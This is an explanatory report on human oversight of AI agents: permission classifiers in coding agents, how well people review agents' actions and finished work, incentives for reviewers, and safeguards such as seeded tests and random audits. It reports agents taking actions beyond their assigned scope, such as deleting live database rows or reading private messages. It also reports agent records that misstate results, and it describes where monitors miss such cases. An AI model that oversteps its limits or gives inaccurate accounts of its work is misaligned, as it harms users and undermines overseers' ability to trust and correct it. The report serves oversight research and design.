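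*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's checker on requests that left limits unstated. A request might ask an agent to clear out old files without saying whose files it could remove. The checker approved 13 of 24 actions that went beyond the intended limits and blocked 19 of 52 that were within them. Its catch rate was therefore about 46%, far below the earlier 89%. The sample is small, and repeated checks of the same 24 actions produced between 10 and 16 misses.

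The checker usually had no way to know whether an action was allowed. Across the three products that Yang and colleagues tested, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits, the share of out-of-scope actions that Claude Code's checker missed fell from 67% to 8%, and the share of permitted actions it blocked fell from 42% to 2%. The added sentence contained the rules used for marking, so 8% is close to a best case.

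A user, however, may know whose files they meant. Human approval could therefore add much more for ambiguous actions than it did for obvious ones, as long as people use what they know. Two other experiments suggest that they sometimes do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had people outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's stated restrictions.

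| Arrangement | People | Bad requests among those shown | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary prompts | 1,053 | One in a session | 14% |
| Yan, a prompt for every action | 34 | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Yan, prompts only for actions a model referred | 44 | 7 of 10 | 54% |
| Hossain, short description | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain, history and combined effect of the action | 20 | 6 of 12 | 76% |

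The testers' low score fits the low-prevalence effect, since dangerous requests were far rarer in their sessions than in the other two experiments. The people, tasks and prompts also differed, so the table can't show how much rarity contributed to the low score. Not every approval in Yan's study was a mistake. For example, most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and few would object to that call even though nobody had asked for it.

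The content of the prompt also matters. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people refused 45% of bad requests when they saw only a short description and 68% when they also saw the exact details, the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps. Organising the same information around the effect of the action raised this to 76%, although the further gain could be due to chance. The fuller prompts took about twice as long to read as the short one, and people refused slightly more legitimate requests. A developer who sees hundreds of prompts a day is unlikely to spend 33 seconds on each.

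The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that the classifier is far better than people clicking through prompts at catching obviously dangerous commands mixed in with many routine ones, but not the broader claim in its headline. Neither the developers' 13.6% nor the classifier's 89% is a general catch rate.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use. From May to June 2026, it collected sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that allowed this use of their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live company database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in automatic mode.

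This evidence is closer to an outcome check than the experiment is, because it concerns damage rather than clicks. But automatic mode was still optional at the time, so users chose their own mode. Developers who turned it on may have been more skilled, or worked for companies with other protections. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, for example, describes engineers at the robotics company Nuro who use automatic mode and separately forbid the most dangerous commands.

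The sessions could also differ, even for the same person. A cloud engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves automatic mode and checks each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. If many users do this, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm. They could then have a higher rate of harm even if manual approval were the safer method.

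The comparison could also mislead because it covers only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of which involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual and 2,625 automatic sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, as Anthropic reported, even though the two modes were equally safe. The systems might flag more harmless automatic sessions because those sessions run longer and contain more actions. The bias could also go the other way, so the true gap might be larger.

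Some "manual" sessions may also have had little human review, because a rule that always allows Python still applies in Manual mode. The 6.3% therefore measures prompts as people use them, including the exceptions they have added. That is a fair comparison for a company choosing a default setting, but it is of little use for judging careful approval. A much better test would randomly assign new users to start in one mode or the other and count harm in all their sessions.

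### How automatic mode works

In automatic mode, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, then lets through actions that only read information and most edits to files in the project folder. The classifier checks most of what remains, including shell commands and requests to outside services. Automatic mode also suspends very broad permissions, such as a rule allowing all Python commands. A user who had such a rule may therefore have more actions checked than before, though by the classifier rather than by a person.

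The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into approving something. In the version Anthropic described when it introduced the system, a quick first stage blocked or passed each action, and a slower second stage reconsidered the blocked ones. The second stage reduced false alarms from 8.5% of ordinary actions to 0.4%, but raised the share of real overreach that got through from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions, much as an airport screener does by requiring stronger evidence before reporting something.

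When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, automatic mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user for approval again. In a run with no user, the blocked action doesn't happen and the agent carries on.

This resembles the factory rules that bring back full inspection, but it is weaker in two ways. Automatic mode resumes as soon as the user approves the action in the prompt, whereas Dodge's plan could require 100 good items in a row before full inspection ended. Also, only blocked actions count towards the limits, so a dangerous action that the classifier misses does not help bring back user review. False alarms do count, and at a rate of 0.4% they alone would reach twenty after about 5,000 checked actions.

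The user then has to decide with less practice. According to Vorwerck, Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in automatic mode than under the old default. The user may not have followed the work for an hour, and the request is for something the classifier has repeatedly judged unsafe. Bainbridge described the same problem for plant operators. When a model in Yan's experiment referred all seven overreaching actions to people, they still approved 46% of them. Rare prompts might get more attention than constant ones, though, and a user who knows about the earlier blocks has a reason to be suspicious.

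### Anthropic's advice on high-stakes changes

Anthropic says automatic mode reduces risk for most users but does not eliminate it. For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, it still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves. Its engineers called the classifier's 17% miss rate an improvement for people who had been skipping prompts but arguably a step backwards for those who approved every action carefully.

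The company's testers approved 86% of dangerous commands, but its advice still makes sense if a responsible engineer checking a few important commands is much more attentive than a tester clicking through dozens. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Switching to Manual mode also replaces the classifier, which checks each command and is very good at spotting obvious dangers, with a person who understands the project.

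Users can stay in automatic mode and still require a prompt for particular commands, such as those that change live systems. They can also state their limits at the start. In the study by Yang and colleagues, this helped the checkers more consistently than using a stronger model did. Claude Code's classifier treats an instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block that action. But the program may lose the instruction when it shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything the agent must never do.

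## Checking the finished work of AI agents

People who stop approving an agent's individual actions usually still check what it delivers. A programmer reads the agent's code before adding it to a project, and an analyst reviews the agent's answer before passing it on. This review comes too late to stop a command that deletes files, but one check can cover an hour of the agent's work. The reviewer has to judge work they did not watch. In two recent experiments, people missed 46% and 61% of the errors in such work, and their confidence poorly predicted whether they had found one.

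### Errors in the record of an agent's steps

An agent that browses the web usually leaves a record of its plan, its actions and the pages it visited. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use these records. Each study used the agent Magentic-UI and had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

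In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could correct the agent as it worked. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers, and ten of twelve attempts to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes.

Most of these failures came from small steps that were easy to overlook. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed that, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching. Another participant saw that the agent was not using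 the official website and decided to trust it anyway. In the failed pizza order, the record listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it although the cart held two.

The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed the requirements for a correct answer and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification, though they took longest with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. But participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's steps had seemed reasonable, and a flowchart can show a sensible plan without showing that the agent misread a page along the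 way.

The full record often contains a warning. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model read the complete records of 95 failed runs. The original error typically came about a fifth of the way through, and in 72% of the runs something in the record contradicted it before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the contradiction. In the other 28% of the 95 runs, even a perfect reader would have needed information from outside the record to detect the error. Warnings are easier to recognise in a run already known to have failed, as these all were, so a person reading an ordinary record would probably spot fewer.

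### A new display and the errors it left

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to the full record and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the ordinary record and four with the new display. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes for each. The counts in the table are calculated from the study's published percentages and averages.

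| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when people recognised an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they recognised an error (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With the new display, overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because people rejected fewer correct answers. They found no more errors than before, though they found them about 40 seconds faster. They also became more confident, especially when they were wrong. Among people using the new display, those who missed an error were on average more confident than those who found one.

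The study was small, and most of these differences could be due to chance. The 95% interval for the rise in confidence among people who missed an error only just excludes zero, and the intervals for accuracy and time include it. Still, the display could plausibly have caused false confidence, because it put a green tick beside each requirement that was marked complete in the agent's record, even when the record was wrong. Participants also tended to check the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. An organisation that judged the new display by speed and reviewers' confidence would have considered it a clear success.

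### Code that passes its tests

Programmers can also get reassurance from running automated tests on an agent's code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the code passes its tests but is still wrong. Thirty-six people each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's code was correct in two of the functions, had a defect that made the supplied tests fail in two, and had a silent defect, which the tests did not detect, in the other two. The instructions stated that the tests covered only basic functionality.

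One task was to calculate a member's balance from a list of charges and refunds. The faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose this error because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the study had results. The rest of the table shows how far they got with the other 43.

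| How the review ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Added only generic checks | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Generic checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" its own code, account for just over half of the 43 failures. Participants did something beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 tasks. Someone using a log that recorded only whether a reviewer had run extra checks would have rated nearly all of them as diligent.

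Participants were also usually confident in their work when they had left the defect in place. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of those 43 tasks (79%), and average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better sign of whether they had fixed it, as long as each rating was compared with the same person's other ratings. Of 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, ten rated their checking as more thorough for the one they fixed, and only one did the reverse.

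More experienced programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so an organisation that assigns review to the people who use agents most may not be choosing its best reviewers.

After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to run extra checks than before, but their checks more often addressed what could go wrong in the task. Practice may explain part of the improvement, and some people had begun to suspect a trap. A visible failure had a weaker effect. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came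 in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is only weak evidence that vigilance fades quickly.

The 39% catch rate does not apply to code review in general. It ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Participants had no stake in the code, and one said the tasks "felt low stakes", which may have lowered the rate. But two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, far more than a reviewer would expect from a good agent, and people usually miss more when errors are rare.

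### Why accuracy alone cannot set the review share

If reviewers miss errors even when they look, an organisation needs to know how much review it takes to reach a given standard. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Scale AI, calculates this for 16 AI systems. Each system answered 750 audit questions about hospital patients' records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan, and gave its confidence in each answer. Answers above a chosen confidence level are accepted, and a person reviews the rest.

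If *c* is the share of answers accepted without review, *a* is the share of those that are right, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that end up right, then

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that *h* was 90%. For each system, they used half of the cases to choose the confidence level that required the least review, aiming five percentage points above the target to be safe. They then tested that choice on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound met the target.

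GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases in the first half and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed them to review 29.6%. At $20 a review, the reviews for 1,000 cases would cost $7,840 with GPT-5.4 and $5,920 with Sonnet 5.

The difference came from how well each system's confidence indicated its mistakes. The table shows estimates of this for 1,000 cases, assuming accuracy was the same in both halves.

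| Per 1,000 cases | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in total | 272 | 275 |
| Cases sent to a person | 392 | 296 |
| Wrong answers among them | 139 | 161 |
| Wrong answers accepted without review | 133 | 114 |

A person reviewing Sonnet 5's work would find that 54% of the cases they received were wrong, compared with 36% for GPT-5.4. Sonnet 5 therefore needed fewer reviews and still let fewer errors past.

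Comparisons at a single target can exaggerate such differences. Two other systems, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, were both right on 66.4% of cases, but Qwen needed a person to review 61.9% of cases and MiniMax only 33.9%. Qwen's stated confidence predicted its mistakes better than MiniMax's did. However, many of Qwen's answers had the same stated confidence, so the arrangement had to send whole blocks of cases to review and overshot the target by 11 points. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence values and qualified only when a person reviewed every case.

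The reviewers' 90% success rate matters just as much, and nobody measured it. It includes answers that were already right when reviewers received them, so reviewers could reach it by correcting a smaller share of the wrong ones. If they never spoil a right answer, the table implies that they would have to correct about 72% of GPT-5.4's wrong answers and 82% of Sonnet 5's. Chatrath and colleagues also report the lowest value of *h* at which each system would still qualify, which is equivalent to correcting about 45% of GPT-5.4's wrong answers and 41% of Sonnet 5's. The programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 39% of silent defects, and at that rate neither system would qualify, though clinicians checking patient records might do much better.

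The cost of a mistake matters too. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for software that reads entries from financial documents. Let *q* be the probability that an entry is right, *L* the loss from an error, *k* the cost of a review and *r* the probability that the entry is wrong after review. Accepting the entry costs (1 − q) × L on average, and reviewing it costs k + r × L. Review is therefore worthwhile only if

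q < 1 − r − k/L

Suppose a review costs $5 and leaves a 2% chance of error. If a mistake costs $100, a person should review entries that are less than 93% likely to be right. If a mistake costs $1,000, the threshold rises to 97.5%. An entry that is 95% likely to be right would need review only in the second case. A company that set one threshold for every kind of entry would review too many entries where mistakes are cheap or too few where they are expensive.

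### Paying people to look for rare errors

These calculations treat the reviewer's success rate as fixed, but Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that it depends on what the reviewer gains from checking. As a system improves, careful checking changes the result less often, so an employer who pays for good results has to pay more to keep reviewers careful. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

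In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version of Bastani and Cachon's result, which they describe as a special case. Their model assumes that the employer cannot see how much effort a reviewer makes and can base pay only on whether the finished items are correct. The reviewer knows the pay rule and the system's error rate, and chooses the level of effort that leaves them best off. More effort catches more errors, but each extra unit of effort is at least as burdensome as the one before and catches no more errors than it did. Pay can never be negative.

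Let *p* be the system's error rate, *e* the reviewer's effort on a scale from 0 to 1, m(*e*) the resulting catch rate and s(*e*) the cost of that effort to the reviewer. If the employer pays *R* for each correct item, the reviewer's expected gain per item is

R × [1 − p(1 − m(e))] − s(e)

A little more effort raises expected pay by R × p × m′(e) and costs s′(e). The reviewer stops where the two are equal, so the employer must offer

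R = s′(e) / [p × m′(e)]

The error rate is in the denominator, so halving it doubles the necessary payment.

Suppose the catch rate equals the effort e, and the effort costs the reviewer e²/2 dollars, so that checking an item as carefully as possible costs 50 cents. A catch rate of 80% then requires R = 0.8/p. The employer must pay $8 per correct item when the system is wrong 10% of the time, $80 when it is wrong 1% of the time and $800 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. The effort costs the reviewer 32 cents per item in all three cases. The payment has to be so large because someone who checks nothing still collects it for every item the system gets right.

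Yin and colleagues show that no pay rule based only on correct results avoids the problem, although a more complicated rule might let pay rise more slowly. That leaves employers with unattractive choices. According to Wharton's account, a rational manager might delay using better AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Wharton also suggests choosing AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people then know where to look for mistakes.

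Yin and colleagues propose seeded tests as a solution. The employer replaces a known share of the system's outputs with deliberate errors and pays a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. In the same example, if 5% of items contain a planted error, a $16 bonus produces an 80% catch rate and costs an average of 64 cents per item, however rarely the system makes its own mistakes. Airports already plant fake weapons to measure screeners' performance. In this scheme, the planted errors would also give reviewers a reason to keep looking. The scheme fails if reviewers can tell planted errors from real ones.

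The paradox depends heavily on the rule that pay cannot be negative. At an error rate of 1%, an $80 fine for each missed error would motivate the reviewer as strongly as an $80 payment for each correct item, and the fines would average only 16 cents per item. But few people would accept a job on those terms, and fines would encourage them to hide mistakes. The model also leaves out professional pride and fear of blame. Radiologists in the MASAI trial found cancers even in a group of scans where only about one in 5,000 led to a diagnosis, so some people keep looking for very rare problems.

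A more serious problem is that the model assumes more effort always finds more errors. In 28 of the 43 failed reviews in the coding study, people put in some extra effort, but their checks did not expose the defect. Higher pay might have led them to think harder about what to test, or only to rerun the same example more times.

### Amazon's disputed return to senior approval

Some organisations may restore review after an expensive failure. Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week in March 2026, including one that stopped customers from checking out for six hours. Internal documents linked a "trend of incidents" to "Gen-AI assisted changes", according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. The Financial Times reported that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes from then on.

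Amazon denied introducing this requirement. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The Wharton article nevertheless presents the extra reviews as fact and describes them as putting people back in the loop.

On Amazon's account, a rule that applied only to code written by AI would have missed the one incident in which AI played a part, because a person made the change. A broader rule for AI-assisted changes would have covered it only if the engineer had mentioned the advice. Even then, the senior engineer would have had to know the wiki page was out of date to catch the problem. Neither side has published a count of errors before and after any change in review, so it isn't possible to tell from this episode whether senior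 approval would help.

### The workload of reviewing AI-written code

Any company that restores review needs people with time to do it, and AI agents can produce code much faster than people can read it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries about pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone must accept before they become part of a project. Respondents were willing to review AI-written changes if the change was limited in scope, came with a reason and evidence of testing, and had a person who would answer questions about it and maintain the code later. Without these, the reviewer has to do the author's job of working out what the change is for and whether it has been tested properly.

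Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis by Zhong and others of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. The AI-written code may have been worse, or reviewers may have been more careful with it, and a count of rounds doesn't measure the time they took. The number of changes could matter more than the extra rounds per change. If agents doubled a team's output and each change needed 11.8% more rounds, reviewers would have about 2.2 times as many rounds and, with the same staff and hours, less than half as much time for each.

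A team in that position may start reviewing a smaller share of its work without deciding to. Duma and others found that many AI-written pull requests receive no review. AI agents do much of the reviewing for the rest, and people often steer the agent instead of examining the code independently.

Some projects have adopted rules in response. Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to the same survey. About three-quarters of those policies require a person to be involved, and half require contributors to disclose their use of AI. But these rules don't give the person more time. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on each short function where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on each one where they missed it. Part of the extra five minutes went into the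 repair, but a reviewer with a long queue may not have that much time.

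## What to require when review is reduced

The eight cases differ in what the organisation gave up and in how much anyone could find out about errors afterwards.

| Case | Review cut | Replacement | Catch rate measured? | Outcome check? | Effect on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory sampling | Inspection of every item | Random samples and a return rule | Usually assumed to be perfect | Not part of the plan | Limited, if the process is steady and inspectors miss nothing |
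| Airport screening | None | None | Yes, with fake weapons | Covert tests | Screeners missed 12% of fakes at one airport |
| Uber | Second operator | Tablet for the remaining operator | No | Crashes, too few to compare | One death; effect of the cut unknown |
| Boeing | Thousands of inspections | Better tools, mechanics' own checks, audits | Company figure of 87% before, none after | None that compared before and after | Unknown |
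| Mammography | 44% of readings | AI risk scores and marks | Yes, in both groups | Cancers diagnosed after a clear scan | More cancers found, no rise in later ones |
| Colonoscopy | None | AI marks on some days | Only indirectly | No count of missed growths | Unaided detection fell in Poland but not clearly elsewhere |
| Coding-agent approvals | Most permission prompts | Automated classifier | Yes, 13.6% for people and 89% for the classifier | Harm in flagged sessions | Less harm in automatic mode, but users chose their mode |
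| Agents' finished work | Approval of each step | Review of the result | Yes, in experiments | Known answers, in experiments only | People missed 46% and 61% of errors in two experiments |

Mammography has both the best evidence and the best result. That doesn't prove that measuring errors reduces them, because an organisation that measures errors may also choose its cuts to review more carefully. But Uber and Boeing both restored some checking without knowing how many errors had got through after the original cut.

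The cases suggest seven requirements for a reduction. An organisation whose errors are cheap and easy to reverse could reasonably skip some of them.

### Evidence from outside the review

An organisation should not use a review's own records to justify cutting that review. Those records depend on the system's fault rate, how many faults the reviewers catch and, as at Boeing, how many they write down. Better evidence could come from customer returns, orders for replacement parts, or a second team that checks the same items without seeing the first team's verdicts.

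Having a second team check the same items also gives an estimate of the catch rate. Suppose both teams check 2,000 items. The first finds 60 faults, the second finds 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The first team caught 40 of the 50 faults that the second team found, so its catch rate is about 80%. Dividing 60 by 80% gives 75 faults in all. The two teams found 70 different ones between them, so about five got past both. This assumes that the teams miss faults independently. If both tend to miss the same faults, more than five got through and the real catch rates are lower.

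Such evidence is slow or expensive to collect. The main result of the mammography trial came three years after its last screening, and a second team doubles the cost of every item it checks. Some errors never come to light, such as the rejection of a loan applicant who would have repaid. An organisation that insisted on outcome data in such cases might never reduce review. It could still run blind second reviews for a few weeks. This is cheapest before the cut, while it still has the reviewers.

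### What a clean record proves

Suppose reviewers check *n* random items and find no errors. If the system's error rate is *p* and reviewers miss nothing, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate that is still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

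p < 3/n

and 300 clean reviews support the statement "the error rate is under 1%".

If reviewers have a catch rate *c*, an item leads to a recorded error with probability *cp* instead of *p*. The limit becomes

p < 3/(cn)

At a catch rate of 50%, the same statement takes 600 clean reviews.

| Catch rate | Clean reviews for "under 1%" | Clean reviews for "under 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 3,000 |
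| 80% | 375 | 3,750 |
| 50% | 600 | 6,000 |
| 39%, as for silent defects in code | 770 | 7,700 |
| 13.6%, as for dangerous commands | 2,200 | 22,000 |

The catch rate is an estimate too. If reviewers catch 40 of 80 seeded faults, the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 61%. A cautious organisation would use 39% and require 770 clean reviews instead of 600.

The organisation also has to decide in advance which reviews count. A system with a 1% error rate has only a 5% chance of passing 300 reviews without an error. But if somebody kept reviewing such a system until they had 300 clean items in a row, they would need about 1,940 items on average, by the formula for Dodge's full inspection. A clean run found this way is much weaker evidence, so it is safer to fix the number of reviews and count every error in them. One error need not rule out a reduction, because the upper limit on the error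 rate after one error in n reviews is about 4.7/n. If reviewers make no mistakes, 475 reviews containing one error support "under 1%" about as well as 300 containing none.

Even a valid finding that the error rate is under 1% may not be good enough. A system that handles 10,000 items a day could still make almost 100 errors daily, and a misspelled name counts the same as a lost payment in that rate. The organisation has to set the limit based on how much harm an error does, and it may need separate limits for minor and serious errors.

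### Catch rates before and after the cut

The formula needs a measured value of *c*, and having a reviewer is no substitute for measuring it. The EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission team, found that people overseeing AI advice in decisions such as lending and recruitment were just as likely to follow it whether or not the developers had programmed the system for fairness. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), likewise concludes that merely including a person is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes.

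The EDPS has since published a voluntary self-assessment tool for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). It goes further than most guidance by including performance indicators such as the error detection rate, regular planted anomalies, and records of how accurately and quickly operators respond to them.

An organisation could meet many of the other requirements without learning much about how well its oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with empirical tests. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that an overseer has had training and has a stop button, but somebody has to watch the overseer work on cases that include bad outputs to learn whether they would notice one and use the button.

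Tests like this need people who know how to run experiments, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. Langer and colleagues also point out that it is unclear how often to repeat the tests, for example after a system update or a change of staff. As the airport figures showed, detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60% takes about 80 seeded faults before review is cut and 80 after. A small office that can't manage this could pool tests with other offices that do the same work, or assume a low catch rate and accept that it will need many more clean reviews.

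Staff may have a more personal objection. Mitchell and colleagues, who propose planting known errors in agents' output, concede that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people treat it as a target. A reviewer whose pay depends on catching planted errors will learn to recognise which errors are planted. They suggest responding to a missed error with a break, a change of task or retraining. That seems a sensible limit on how managers use the results, at least for individuals, whose scores are noisy.

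Software can also collect signs of careless review that take less effort to gather. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving as much as before, whether they spend no longer on complicated work than on simple work, and whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Each sign may have an innocent explanation, such as an experienced reviewer working faster, so these signs are better for deciding when to run another seeded test than for estimating the catch rate.

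### A permanent random sample

If people review only the items a system flags, nobody learns how many errors are in the rest. Part of the remaining review should therefore cover a random sample of all items, including those the system rated safe. The EDPS checklist has a similar provision for auditing a sample of decision logs, for example 10%, with both positive and negative outcomes included.

Suppose a system flags 1,000 of 10,000 items a day and passes the other 9,000. Checking 1% of the passed items adds 90 reviews a day. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, it takes 3,750 reviews that find no errors, or about 42 working days, to show that the error rate among passed items is under 0.1%. Reviewers should not know which items the system rated safe, because a low risk score gives them a reason to look less carefully.

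Checking even a small random sample of low-scoring scans would reveal a large failure. A radiologist might call these checks a waste of time, since readers in the mammography trial found only about two cancers per 10,000 low-scoring scans. But if a software fault gave low scores to scans with obvious tumours, and 1% of low-scoring scans had one, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those scans.

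### Limits for each task and version

A good record should reduce review only for the task and system version that produced it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, describes AI agents as highly capable in some areas and less so in others. Agents do well in software partly because programs can check the results and errors surface quickly. A qualified person has to assess legal work, and in long-term planning an early mistake affects every later step. An agent's record on code is therefore weak evidence about its work on contracts. A clean record on contracts is also weaker evidence than an equally long one on code, because more errors in the contracts may not have surfaced yet.

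An update can change the errors a system makes and what reviewers need to look for. The EDPS checklist asks organisations to re-evaluate human oversight after each update, because a change in the system's logic can make operators' earlier training obsolete. An organisation can do this only if it knows about the update, so its contract should require the supplier to notify it of every update.

Setting a separate limit for each task multiplies the work. Even with perfect reviewers, ten tasks need 3,000 clean reviews to show an error rate under 1%, instead of 300. A task with five items a day takes 60 working days to reach 300 reviews, and 120 to reach the 600 it needs if reviewers catch only half the errors. If the supplier updates the system every three months and each update resets the count, that task will never qualify, and the organisation could reasonably complain that a full reset amounts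 to a ban on reducing review.

There is a cheaper way to reset when the organisation can run both versions on the same items. Where the two outputs are identical, the old record still applies, so people need to check only the items on which they differ. If the versions disagree on 3% of 10,000 items, that means 300 reviews. The new error rate cannot be higher than

old error rate + share of items where the new output is both different and wrong

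and the reviews estimate the last term. This works well for classifying scans or reading invoices. It works badly for agents that write code or reports, because two runs of even the same version seldom produce the same text. An organisation could instead give the new version a stored set of tasks with known errors to avoid, although a supplier that has seen those tasks could train on them.

### Human approval for irreversible actions

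Random samples and outcome checks usually reveal an error only after it has taken effect. That is acceptable for an invoice that can be corrected next week, but not for a deleted database with no backup. Actions that nobody can undo should therefore still require a person's approval as well as an automated check. The EDPS checklist calls for more than one person to independently oversee decisions with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights, such as those in disciplinary proceedings.

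The workload of having a person approve each irreversible action may be manageable. Anthropic found that about 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would need 80 approvals, and one reviewer working an eight-hour day would have six minutes for each.

Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. An organisation that relies on human approval should therefore run seeded tests on a copy of its systems to find out whether its own reviewers, with six minutes per action, do better than that. It also has to recognise which actions are irreversible, which is hard because a script that looks harmless can delete files.

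Making the action reversible is often the better solution. A company can keep deleted files for 30 days or hold new payments overnight, which gives its other checks time to find a mistake. But it can't take back a confidential document that an agent has already sent to a customer.

### A trigger and the people to act on it

Before factories reduce inspection, they decide what will bring full inspection back. Other organisations should do the same, because managers under pressure to deliver can always find a reason to wait for one more week of data.

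Suppose a system has an error rate of 0.2%, and one reviewer checks a random 1,000 of its 10,000 items a day and catches 80% of the errors in them. The reviewer finds 1.6 errors a day on average. A rule that restores full review when the reviewer finds six or more errors in a day would be triggered by chance about once in 165 working days. If the error rate jumped to 1%, the reviewer would find about eight errors a day, and the rule would have an 81% chance of being triggered on the first day.

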